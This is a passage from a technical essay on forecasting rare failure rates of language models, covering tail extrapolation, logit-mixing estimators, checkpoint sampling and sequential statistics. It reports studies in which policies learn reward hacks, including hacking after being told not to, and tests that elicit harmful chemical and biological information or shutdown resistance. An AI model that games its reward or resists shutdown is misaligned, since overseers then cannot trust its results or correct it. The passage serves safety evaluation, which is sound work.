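| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2.1% |

The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore fail about 2% of the time. The fitted values are $a\approx-8.0$ and $b\approx-22.4$. With the sign as printed, the forecast would be almost 99%.

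The elicitation probability rose tenfold between the two measured rows. Extending that trend directly would instead give 10% for the worst of 100,000 prompts and an impossible 1,000% for the worst of 10 million. The double logarithm in the score $\psi$ lets the forecast approach 100% but never exceed it.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions, including the Gumbel family, whose upper tail becomes a straight line when plotted as $\log S$. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel family by analogy with pretraining, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used. They treat drawing more prompts as a kind of further optimisation. This analogy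 is a reason to try the line, but the evidence for it has to come from the tests.

Schwarzer and Niekum add that a straight tail is a stronger condition than having maxima of the Gumbel type. Normally distributed scores have such maxima, but their tail keeps getting steeper. The top 1% begins at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.1% begins at 3.09. A line through those two points puts the one-in-100,000 score at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26.

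### The worst prompt and the average rate

The 2% forecast is for the worst prompt in 100,000, while the true rate is an average over all prompts. If the line in the example held for the whole distribution, the true rate would be about 8 in a million, about 2,700 times lower than the forecast, and the top 1% of prompts would account for about 70% of that rate. But the evaluator fitted the line only to the top 1%. The other 99% could have elicitation probabilities anywhere up to 0.01%, so the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 10,000.

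An evaluator who wants the true rate should therefore use measured probabilities for ordinary prompts and the forecast only for the extreme ones, then average the two, weighting each by its share of the prompts. Jones and colleagues combine measured and forecast values in a similar way to calculate *aggregate risk*, their term for the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ prompts once. At a true rate of 8 in a million, 100,000 prompts would have slightly more than an even chance of producing a failure, even though the worst prompt fails only 2% of the time.

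The failure rate on the worst prompt matters when someone is looking for a jailbreak, because they can find that prompt and use it repeatedly. For a policy that hacks its coding tasks in ordinary use, the average over tasks is usually more relevant.

### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues ran their main tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For each of 19 chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful information. The researchers used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, then compared the forecasts with the actual maximum.

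Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to *all* the evaluation scores, which amounts to assuming that the negative log-probabilities are log-normal. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
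| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method did better than the baseline throughout. It also underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The baseline's fit depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which may be of little use for predicting the worst ones.

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger evaluations reduced the error, from 1.3 to 2.3 with 100 prompts down to 1.2 to 1.5 with 1,000.

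Most of these tests used the probability of a fixed sentence or a key word. A smaller test, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, is closer to how an evaluator would measure misbehaviour. For each substance, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing the key word. The method's average error was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the deployment maximum would equal the highest probability in the evaluation. When some deployment prompt exceeded 50% but no evaluation prompt did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. However, the forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts, and the probabilities were much larger than in the main tests, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

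They also tested multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as resisting a shutdown. Here they varied the instructions rather than the question. The average error in the highest probability was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline, but the two methods did about equally well when averaged over sets of ten questions. A policy choosing between two letters is also much easier to score than an agent that may cheat partway through a long task.

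### Why the forecast usually errs high, and when it errs low

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors come from. If $\hat Q$ is the forecast score and $Y$ is the highest score that actually occurs in deployment, then

$$\hat Q-Y=T+C-G+\text{remainder}$$

The *rank term* $T$ comes from fitting a line to a few random scores. It is positive on average for almost any practical choice of sample sizes, so the forecast tends to be too high even if the tail is perfectly straight. This is partly because the method regresses the logarithm of the share on the score. Chance variation in the scores then flattens the line, and a flatter line reaches one in $n$ at a higher score.

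This bias grows as the forecast extends further. Let $q'$ be the increase in the one-in-$n$ score when $\log n$ increases by 1. With ten scores and a straight tail, the forecast is too high by an average of $1.37q'$ when the deployment has 10 times as many prompts as the evaluation, $2.10q'$ for 100 times and $2.84q'$ for 1,000 times. These figures compare the forecast with the true one-in-$n$ score. The highest score in an actual deployment is typically a little higher than that, so the forecast exceeds it by $0.58q'$ less on average.

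In the worked example $q'$ is 0.125, so an evaluator who fitted the line to the top ten scores from 1,000 prompts would overestimate the one-in-100,000 score by 0.26 on average. An error of that size turns a true 2% into a forecast of 5%. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were likewise more often too high than too low. In an experiment on choosing which model should write attack prompts, the overestimate also grew with the length of the forecast.

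The *curvature term* $C$ appears when the tail curves away from the line. The forecast is too high if extreme scores become rare faster than the line predicts, as with a normal distribution, and too low if they become rare more slowly.

The *occupancy term* $G$ is the most worrying, because it makes the forecast too low without leaving any trace in the evaluation. It arises when a small share $\varepsilon$ of prompts fails in a different and much worse way. With $m$ evaluation prompts and $N$ deployment prompts, the chance that the evaluation misses this group and the deployment doesn't is

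$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\right]$$

If one prompt in 10,000 belongs to the group, an evaluation of 1,000 prompts contains none of these prompts 90% of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 almost certainly contains some. The evaluator then fits the line only to ordinary prompts, and the fit can look excellent. Under-coverage causes the analogous problem in importance sampling.

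Schwarzer and Niekum built a reinforcement learning experiment around this problem. A policy had ten moves to reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid without stepping on traps, which it could see. Most layouts had no traps, but about 1 in 650 was densely trapped. The score was *regret*, the best possible reward minus the policy's expected reward, and the researchers could calculate it exactly. They used the ten highest scores in a set of 96 layouts to forecast the worst regret in a set of 1,920. By the formula above, about 82% of such pairs of sets have trapped layouts in the large set and none in the small one.

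They trained the policy to make its failures easier to forecast and left the forecasting method unchanged. At each step, the program randomly split sets of layouts into a small part and a large part, made the forecast from the small part, and adjusted the policy to reduce the forecast error. It blocked adjustments that would have reduced the error by making the policy worse on some layout. For comparison, they trained another copy of the policy only to reduce its regret on the same layouts. They also tried correcting the forecasts afterwards with a linear formula learned from the training layouts.

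| Method | Reduction in squared forecast error | With linear correction | Reduction in worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 6 times | none |
| Training to reduce regret | 15 times | 26 times | 2.6 times |
| Training for forecastable failures | 14 times | 52 times | 3.5 times |

The results are averages over 30 random seeds, on layouts held out of training. They show that the method can work with a score other than elicitation probability, and that training can make a policy's worst failures more predictable. They don't solve the evaluator's problem, because the training layouts contained examples of the rare failure. An evaluator who has such examples could test the policy on them directly.

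In a second experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. The same training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model but only 1.4 for an 8-billion-parameter one, with three seeds. Much of the difference arose because the larger model's forecasts were more accurate to begin with.

### Mixing the policy with a less safe model

*Logit Path Extrapolation*, which Pernice and Aranguri introduced in 2026, also uses a graded quantity, but grades the model instead of the prompts. It requires a second model that fails more often. At each token, the program mixes the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. If $\pi$ is the policy and $u$ the less safe model, the mixture assigns the next token a probability proportional to

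$$\pi(\text{token})^{\alpha}\;u(\text{token})^{1-\alpha}$$

The mixture is the original policy at $\alpha=1$ and the less safe model at $\alpha=0$. The evaluator measures the failure rate at values of $\alpha$ where failures are common, fits a line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends it to $\alpha=1$. Suppose the mixture fails 30% of the time at $\alpha=0.5$, 3% at 0.6 and 0.3% at 0.7. The rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so the forecast for the original policy is 3 in a million.

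The mixing step builds on Goodfire's *model diff amplification*, an earlier technique that exposes rare behaviour by exaggerating the change fine-tuning makes to a model. When a small language model had been fine-tuned on data that included bad medical advice, the technique made harmful answers to an unrelated prompt 10 to 300 times more common.

Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on Qwen 3 4B. The less safe model was a copy with its tendency to refuse removed. They took harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, and split them into those it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts and those it never did. The method separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many rollouts. This comparison tests only whether the estimates are in roughly the right order, so the method would score the same if every estimate were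 ten times too low.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared extrapolated failure rates with directly measured ones. They start with a base model and a copy fine-tuned to fail less often. Reversing the fine-tuning change and continuing past the base model makes the failure common enough to measure. In their main example, Qwen3-8B has to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Using a line through four points along this path, from 4,096 rollouts in total, they estimated both models' failure rates to within a factor of about 2.5 of the directly measured rates. Direct measurement took about 87 times as many rollouts.

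Their method, ALE, needs only one such point. If $P(\alpha)$ is the total probability of all failing outputs $y$, its slope on the logarithmic scale is

$$\frac{d\log P(\alpha)}{d\alpha}=\sum_{y\text{ fails}}\frac{p_\alpha(y)}{P(\alpha)}\;\frac{d\log p_\alpha(y)}{d\alpha}$$

The slope is the average, over failing outputs, of how fast each output's log-probability changes along the path. The evaluator can calculate that speed for every sampled failure from the token probabilities, so one batch of rollouts provides both the rate and the slope. ALE chooses the point on the path by measuring how far the amplified model's outputs have moved from the base model's, which doesn't require a judge. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured value. With about 1,000 judged rollouts, the method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

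Reichherzer and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line. The line is likely to bend if the policy can fail in several ways. Suppose the failures in the earlier example are all deliberate cheating, and the policy also cheats by accident once in 100,000 rollouts, regardless of the mixture. The accidental cases are too rare to affect the measurements at 30%, 3% and 0.3%, so the forecast stays at 3 in a million while the true rate is 13 in a million. EleutherAI's early exploits, most of which seemed accidental, would have caused this kind of error.

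It isn't settled whether extrapolation is better than reweighting. Pernice and Aranguri report that their method clearly beat importance sampling, but they used the less safe model as the proposal for whole answers, which tends to produce very uneven weights. Reichherzer and colleagues found reweighting more accurate for short pieces of code that fail in only one way, but extrapolation avoided reweighting's large misses on longer functions that can fail in several ways. Wu and Hilton found in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that importance sampling tended to do better than a different kind of extrapolation, based on a model's internal activations. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* likewise reports that its activation-based methods had not beaten importance sampling. These methods are attractive because they may not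 require anyone to find an input on which the model fails.

### Applying the methods at successive checkpoints

To use the Gumbel-tail method during training, an evaluator would measure elicitation probabilities on prompts from the same distribution at each checkpoint and fit a new line each time. If the failure is represented by a fixed text, testing 1,000 prompts at each of five checkpoints takes only 5,000 passes through the model. But a policy that reasons before it answers can produce the same text after many different chains of reasoning, and a single pass doesn't sum the text's probability over all of them.

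Repeated sampling avoids that problem but takes many rollouts. With 100 answers per prompt, the same plan takes 500,000, over three times the 150,000 needed to rule out a rate of 0.01% at all five checkpoints by counting. It would also miss most of the information in the worked example, because a prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.1% produces no failures in 100 answers 90% of the time. Jones and colleagues suggest sampling less from prompts that are unlikely to be among the worst, which would reduce the number of rollouts. Even so, because the estimates are noisy, choosing the ten highest favours prompts that failed more often than usual by luck.

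These forecasts would extend to more prompts at the same checkpoint, not to later training steps. The evaluator would still need a trend to estimate the rate between checkpoints or after the last one. Comparing forecasts across checkpoints is also difficult because the rank term's bias is proportional to $q'$. If training stretches the tail, the bias grows and makes the increase in risk look larger than it is. A new kind of failure that affects few prompts could also go unnoticed at every checkpoint.

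Logit Path Extrapolation and ALE need a second model with the same token vocabulary, and the full token probabilities of both models. A developer has these for any two checkpoints of one run. In the five-checkpoint example, the step-1,000 policy could serve as the less safe model for step 750. The step-1,000 policy fails only about 3% of the time, so the evaluator would probably have to exaggerate the difference between the two, as ALE does. A mixture of the two checkpoints can't stand in for the policy at step 875, because training may have taken a different route between them. The evaluator would also have to find a new range for the fit with each pair of checkpoints, because the same $\alpha$ produces a different amount of change in each pair.

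None of the experiments described here followed a reinforcement learning run from checkpoint to checkpoint. Jones and colleagues tested finished models, and Schwarzer and Niekum compared policies before and after their special training. ALE comes closest, because it estimates the failure rate before and after fine-tuning. To test either method properly, a developer would need a training run in which the behaviour eventually becomes common, forecasts made while it is still rare, and enough direct rollouts at those early checkpoints to measure the true rates.

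## How far the rate can move between checkpoints and between runs

How much a fitted trend helps depends on how quickly misbehaviour spreads during training. Researchers can measure that speed directly when a program labels every training rollout, and several groups have done so for reward hacking.

### How quickly a hack spreads

In Prime Intellect's experiments, a one-billion-parameter model wrote short texts under explicit constraints, such as a fixed number of sentences. Part of its reward secretly depended on whether the text contained a particular word, so a program could detect the hack without error. When the model learned to exploit the word "silver", the word's frequency stayed near zero at first, then rose to about 50% in roughly 20 steps. The checkpoints in the five-checkpoint example are 250 steps apart, so a rise this fast could begin and end between two of them.

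Other hacks spread more slowly. Wang and colleagues had two language models score the answers of a four-billion-parameter policy. One graded each answer against a list of criteria for the task, and the other checked for a planted bias, such as whether the answer praised itself. The policy's reward was

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the score for the task and $b$ is 1 if the answer shows the biased feature and 0 otherwise.

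Wang and colleagues define onset using two signals, each averaged over five steps. One is the mean difference between $r$ and $r_{\text{clean}}$. Because the bonus is 0.5, a difference of 0.10 means that 20% of the answers earned it. The other is the share of top-scoring answers in which a separate pattern-matching program finds the shortcut. Onset is the first step at which both signals reach their thresholds. They calculated it for every combination of three thresholds for the difference (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They report the most common, earliest and latest of the twelve results.

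| Training data | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| Health questions | Friendly closing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| Instruction following | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |

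The range allows for hacks that spread gradually, such as the three-part format, for which a single step would look far too exact.

In every run except the one with the three-part format, the shortcut's rate rose by at least 40% (presumably percentage points) within 100 steps of onset. The three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Wang and colleagues suggest that it spread slowly because it was hard to produce. When they asked the untrained model for each pattern, it produced the three-part format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

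All of these runs used the same starting model and training algorithm, so an evaluator who doesn't yet know what the hack will be can't assume either a jump or a smooth curve. With checkpoints 250 steps apart, the rate of most of these hacks would appear to jump from one checkpoint to the next, even though it passed through every value in between.

### What the starting rate predicts

If the starting rate determined the later rates in a run, an evaluator could use most of the rollouts at step 0. Prime Intellect provides the best evidence that the starting rate and later rates are linked. In one experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

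| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% | Average rise in log-odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | none |

Rarer words took longer to spread. The last column varies almost fourfold, whereas it would be constant if the log-odds followed the same straight line in every run. The rare words gained more slowly, as in the simple model of training in which the log-odds curve bends upwards.

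The starting shares are uncertain. All six match whole-number counts out of 640, which suggests that the three smallest are based on one, two and three stories. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 1 in 640 runs from 0.004% to 0.87%, so the data can't establish that "Tuesday" was rarer than "ocean" at the start.

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor" below which a hack is safe. The experiment supports this down to a probability of about one in a thousand. But at 128 texts per step, the policy would produce a one-in-a-million behaviour only about once in 7,800 steps, and the optimiser could not reinforce it before then.

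In the same post, the speed also depended on how the program scored the visible task. With "silver" as the rewarded word throughout, the step at which it reached 50% ranged from 38 to 77. It spread fastest when a text had to pass every check to earn anything. The model almost never managed that, so the hidden word was almost the only thing that could raise the reward.

In 325 runs on programming problems, covering 33 training recipes and two model sizes, Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate could take substantially longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. Changing the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts per prompt or the learning rate also shifted the onset, even with the same initial policy. The starting rate is informative when everything else in training stays the same, as in Prime Intellect's table, where only the word changed, but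 it is a poor basis for comparing different recipes.

How often a shortcut occurs in answers that also do the task well may be a better early sign of a hack than the rate itself. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps of each run, before any hack had taken off. Shortcuts that tended to accompany good answers generally took over sooner, presumably because the optimiser reinforced both together. The rank correlation between this measure and the onset of the hack is −0.83, but with only six runs, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 6% of the time.

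### Simulating a run before training

Since no single measurement at the start determines the onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that follows the whole recipe. In most of their runs, the policy solves a programming problem after reading that a function called run_tests() will check the answer. The policy can cheat by writing that function itself. For each training prompt, the simulator stores three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It works as follows:

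1. Estimate the starting probabilities from 1,024 answers per prompt by the untrained policy.
2. Select the prompts that the recipe schedules for the next step, and draw an outcome at random for each rollout.
3. Compare each outcome's reward with the others for that prompt, as GRPO does.
4. Update the probabilities for every prompt, including prompts outside the batch, and return to the second step.

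Leaving out a term that smooths successive updates, the rule for the last step is

$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta_t\,(A_t\odot\Delta_t+b_t)$$

Here $\Delta_t$ contains, for every prompt, how much the log-odds of a correct answer and of a hack, each relative to "anything else", have changed since the start. The learning rate is $\eta_t$, and $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the outcomes just drawn and on a set of numbers describing how much rewarding a behaviour on one prompt affects the others. Deng and colleagues choose the numbers that make the outcomes in a few real reference runs most probable.

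Repeating the simulation gives a spread of onsets, because a rare hack may turn up early in one simulation and late in another. In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset for each of eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five others gave an average error of 23.5%. One recipe had zero error with both methods, probably because its runs never reached onset and the researchers recorded the final step instead. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

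A simulation of a smaller model's training could beat real runs partly because the five held-out runs are also a noisy sample. If one set of five has a median onset at step 90 and the other at step 110, using either to predict the other gives an error of 20 steps, while a forecast of 100 is 10 steps off for each. Even a perfectly centred forecast would therefore have roughly half the error of the five-run method. The simulator's error is just under half, so it did about as well as this test could show. The five-run method's error of 23.5% is also larger than the typical distance between five runs and the recipe's true median, which is about 17% if the onsets are roughly normally distributed.

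A developer who wants to stop before hacking becomes widespread will care more about early onsets than about the median onset. For the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset, the simulator's average error score was almost the same as that of five real runs (7.9% compared with 8.3%).

The simulator takes much less compute, though. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, and a single run of the larger model took about 49. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to screen many possible prompt orders. In real training, runs with the four orders they selected reached onset 96.6% later on average than runs with four ordinary ones.

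The method requires reference runs in which the hack occurs, a label for each rollout and the same pool of prompts. The result is a forecast for a training recipe. It can't show whether a particular run reached onset before or after step 750, because the simulator uses no data from that run.

### Variation between repeated runs

The 23.5% error can also be used to estimate how much runs of the same recipe differ. If onsets are roughly normal with standard deviation $s$, two medians of five runs differ by about $0.6s$ on average, so a 23.5% difference implies that $s$ is around 40% of the typical onset. If the typical onset is step 200, about a third of runs would have their onset before step 120 or after step 280.

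This variation makes averages across runs misleading. Suppose the rate always jumps from 0 to 100% within 20 steps, but the jump comes anywhere between steps 150 and 350. The average over many runs then climbs steadily for about 200 steps. A logistic curve could fit that average closely without matching any individual run.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute repeated an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to hack its coding tasks began to misbehave elsewhere. They trained four models on invented documents describing three hacks, then on coding problems where those hacks worked, with two random seeds per model. Both Olmo models (7 and 32 billion parameters) learned to hack with both seeds, but neither GPT-OSS model did with either seed.

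Agreement between two seeds is weak evidence about the next one. If neither of two runs learns to hack, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would is 78%, by the same formula that bounds a rate after a test that finds no misbehavior. With five such runs, the bound is still 45%.

Seeds with similar hacking results also differed in other behaviour. On an evaluation called Frame Colleague, the judge found misaligned behaviour in 65% of answers from one run of the smaller Olmo model and 39% from the other. For the larger model, the rates were 25% and 15%. All the rates on this evaluation are whole percentages, which would fit 100 answers per run. With that many answers, the 26-point difference is almost four standard errors, too large to be sampling noise, but the 10-point difference could be noise. Some of the variation may come from the choice of checkpoint, because Golechha and colleagues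 picked one by hand for each run, just after hacking peaked.

### Hacks that disappear and return

In another set of runs, Golechha and colleagues described the hacks in the prompt and told the model not to use them. One run of the larger Olmo model learned to hack anyway and later stopped. They saw a related pattern in several long runs, where the reward collapsed to almost zero and the model then learned to hack again, more robustly than before. They don't know why this happened, but mention a malfunction of the training process as a possible cause.

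An evaluator who tested only the low point would find little hacking and could wrongly conclude that the model had never learned to hack. But the ordinary training log would show the collapse in reward, which could prompt a developer to test the checkpoints before and after it.

A rate can also fall because the prompts have changed. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two large models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Partway through training, they added a strongly worded instruction never to hack. The hacking rate dropped but soon rose again. The instruction changed the prompt distribution $D$, so the true rate could fall at once without any change in the policy. An evaluator could separate the effect of the instruction from a change in the policy by testing the same checkpoint with and without the instruction.

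### What dense training logs can replace

Logging every step removes the need to interpolate between checkpoints, at least for behaviour on the training prompts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, describes an unusually large log of this kind. Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models in the series.

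Sampling error hardly matters at this scale. At a rate of 2%, the standard error for one step is 0.09 percentage points if the rollouts are independent. If all 16 rollouts on a prompt behaved alike, the standard error would be 0.35 points. A sudden rise in confirmed hacks would show up at the step where it happened.

However, 2% of 25,000 is up to 500 rollouts per step, and the log includes only hacks the grader confirmed. On most coding tasks, the grader compared rollouts only when some had passed the tests and others had failed. If all 16 rollouts passed by cheating, the grader would not examine them, so finding that kind of hack would depend on separate audits by Xiaomi's team. The team also set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero, which removes the usual reason for them to spread. The flat curve is therefore good evidence that *detected* hacking stayed rare under this rule, but it doesn't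 show how fast hacking would have spread without it.

Logs of training rollouts also can't replace held-out tests. The two runs of the smaller Olmo model both learned to hack, but differed by 26 points on Frame Colleague. The models trained by Yudelson and Ivanov hacked often but scored close to zero on six tests of broader misalignment, except on one test that one of the models sometimes failed even before training. A steep rise in hacking in the log is a good reason to test nearby checkpoints, but the size of the rise doesn't predict the test results.

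An evaluator also cannot copy the spacing of checkpoints from another run, because the same number of steps can cover very different amounts of training. One step in *MiMo-V2.6* contains almost 200 times as many rollouts as one of Prime Intellect's, and the learning rates also differ.

### Dividing a fixed number of rollouts

For held-out behaviour, the evaluator still has to decide where to spend a limited number of rollouts. Suppose the developer in the example saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. The 1,000 rollouts could go to five checkpoints or to twenty:

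| | 5 checkpoints, 200 rollouts each | 20 checkpoints, 50 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between tested checkpoints | 250 | 50 |
| 95% upper bound at a checkpoint with no cases | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| Chance that a checkpoint with a 3% rate shows a case | 99.8% | 78% |
| Chance of catching a 100-step episode at a 1% rate | 35% | 63% |
| Chance of catching a 100-step episode at a 10% rate | 40% | over 99.9% |

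The last two rows assume that the behaviour appears at a random point in the run, lasts 100 steps and is absent otherwise. "Catching" it means seeing at least one case. With five checkpoints, the whole 100-step episode falls between two of them 60% of the time. With twenty, two always fall inside the episode.

If the rate is constant, the two plans are equally likely to produce at least one case. If it changes slowly and smoothly, a fitted trend is about as precise under either plan, but twenty counts provide more chances to detect that the assumed shape is wrong. The main advantage of the five-checkpoint plan is a tighter bound at each checkpoint, which matters for decisions about a single checkpoint.

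Denser testing also locates a lasting change more precisely, though the gain is smaller than the spacing suggests. If the rate is zero until some step and 3% from then on, a flagged rollout proves that the change has already happened, but a clean checkpoint can miss it, because 50 rollouts at a 3% rate contain no cases 22% of the time. By the rule of three, ruling out an earlier change with 95% confidence takes about 100 clean rollouts. With 50 rollouts per checkpoint, the evaluator therefore has to go back two clean checkpoints from the first flagged one, which places the change within 100 steps instead of 50. The five-checkpoint plan places it within 250. If the new rate is only 1%, ruling out an earlier change takes about 300 clean rollouts, and the windows grow to 300 and 500 steps, respectively.

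The rollouts don't have to be divided equally. An evaluator who mainly needs to judge the final model could run 600 at the last checkpoint and 40 at each of ten earlier ones. If the judge flags nothing, the upper bound is 0.5% for the final model and 7.2% for each of the others. This split is sensible when the earlier tests only need to catch large changes. But each extra checkpoint adds set-up work, which can be substantial for large models and complicated scenarios.

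### Returning to saved checkpoints

With saved checkpoints, the evaluator can use part of the sampling budget first and then decide where to look more closely. In the example, the evaluator can locate a jump between steps 750 and 1,000 by halving the interval four times. Each halving requires a test with up to a 2.6% chance of picking the wrong half, so the chance of at least one error is up to about 10%. Retesting both ends of the final interval with fresh rollouts would expose most such errors.

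A search for a single jump can go wrong even without bad luck. If a hack appears, disappears and returns, halving finds one of the changes, which may not be the first. If the rate rises gradually, there may be no clear point of change. At the logistic fit's rate of 1.3% for step 875, the judge would flag the two rollouts needed to classify that checkpoint as "after the change" about 73% of the time.

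The evidence for choosing test points adaptively is limited. Wang and colleagues compared their log-searching agent with two simpler monitors that read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. Each monitor missed three of the six hacks, while the agent missed none. The misses were all on the health questions. In two of those runs the hack began before step 100, so most of the sampled steps presumably came after it, and the spacing is unlikely to be the main cause of the misses. Unlike the monitors, the agent could also calculate statistics across the whole log.

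A more efficient search would take into account how strongly each result indicates whether a checkpoint is before or after the jump. With the fitted rates of 0.125% before the jump and 3% after it, a sample of 200 rollouts with no cases is about 340 times as probable before the jump as after it. A sample with three cases is 44 times as probable after the jump as before it, but a sample with two cases is only 1.8 times as probable, so a rule that treats two cases as decisive relies on almost no evidence.

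In the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the evaluator samples rollouts until the evidence is strong enough to decide. The evaluator starts with a ratio of 1, multiplies it by 24 for each flagged rollout (3% divided by 0.125%) and by 0.971 for each clean one, and stops when it goes above 32 or below 1/32. These limits keep each kind of error to about 3%. The evaluator can conclude that the jump hasn't happened after about 120 clean rollouts in a row, or that it has if a second flagged rollout appears within roughly the first 100. Most tests would therefore need well under 200 rollouts.

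### Why repeated looks need different bounds

Wald's test remains valid when a developer checks the results after every rollout, but ordinary tests and confidence intervals do not. If a developer tests 20 checkpoints at the 5% level and pauses training whenever a test indicates that the rate exceeds an agreed limit, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 64%.

Adding rollouts at the same checkpoint causes a similar problem. An evaluator can show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1% by finding no cases of misbehavior in 299 rollouts, at most one in 473, at most two in 628, or at most three in 773. Each plan is valid if the evaluator chooses it in advance. But an evaluator who starts with 299 rollouts and extends the sample to the next size after each failure has four chances to pass. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the probability of wrongly declaring it lower is then about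 11% instead of 5%, and further extensions raise it more.

Choosing a new checkpoint because of earlier results is less of a problem. New rollouts at step 875 are an unbiased sample of that policy, even if the evaluator went there because of the six cases at step 1,000. The evaluator still has to split the 5% error allowance among all the tests. With the five original tests and four more in the search, the upper bound for a test that finds no cases in 200 rollouts rises to 2.6%. If the evaluator returns to a checkpoint because its first count was high, that count overstates the rate on average, so it is safer to estimate the rate from the new rollouts alone.

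Splitting the error allowance also works for repeated looks at one checkpoint if the evaluator fixes the maximum number of looks beforehand. Splitting a 5% allowance equally among four looks gives each 1.25%, and ruling out a rate of 1% at the first look then takes 437 clean rollouts instead of 299.

A *confidence sequence* removes the need to fix that number. It gives an interval after every rollout, and there is at least a 95% chance that *all* the intervals contain the true rate. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason. One way to construct it is to compute, for each candidate rate $p$ after $X$ cases in $n$ rollouts, the ratio

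$$R_n(p)=\frac{\dfrac{1}{\pi}\displaystyle\int_0^1\theta^{X-1/2}(1-\theta)^{n-X-1/2}\,d\theta}{p^X(1-p)^{n-X}}$$

The denominator is the probability of the observed results if the rate is $p$. The numerator is the average of that probability over all possible rates $\theta$, weighted by the Jeffreys prior (here $\pi$ is the number 3.14, not the policy). If $p$ is the true rate, the ratio starts at 1, and its expected value after the next rollout always equals its current value. A nonnegative quantity with this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The interval after $n$ rollouts therefore contains every rate whose ratio is still below 20.

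This freedom makes the intervals wider. For 0 cases in 200, the upper bound is 3.1%, about twice the 1.5% from a test of planned size. For 0 in 1,000, it is 0.7% instead of 0.3%. An evaluator who can fix the number of rollouts in advance gets a tighter bound by doing so. A confidence sequence suits a developer who watches results arrive during training and may stop the run at any moment. A developer who tracks several checkpoints this way again has to divide the error allowance among them. With five checkpoints, each ratio would have to reach 100 instead of 20 to exclude a rate.

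## Whether the counted events are the behaviour in question

The calculations so far treat the judge's verdicts as correct, but a judge misses some misbehaving rollouts and flags some clean ones. Its *sensitivity* $s$ is the probability that it flags a rollout that shows the behaviour, and its *false-positive rate* $f$ is the probability that it flags one that doesn't. Many papers report specificity, $1-f$, instead of $f$.

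### False flags at a low rate

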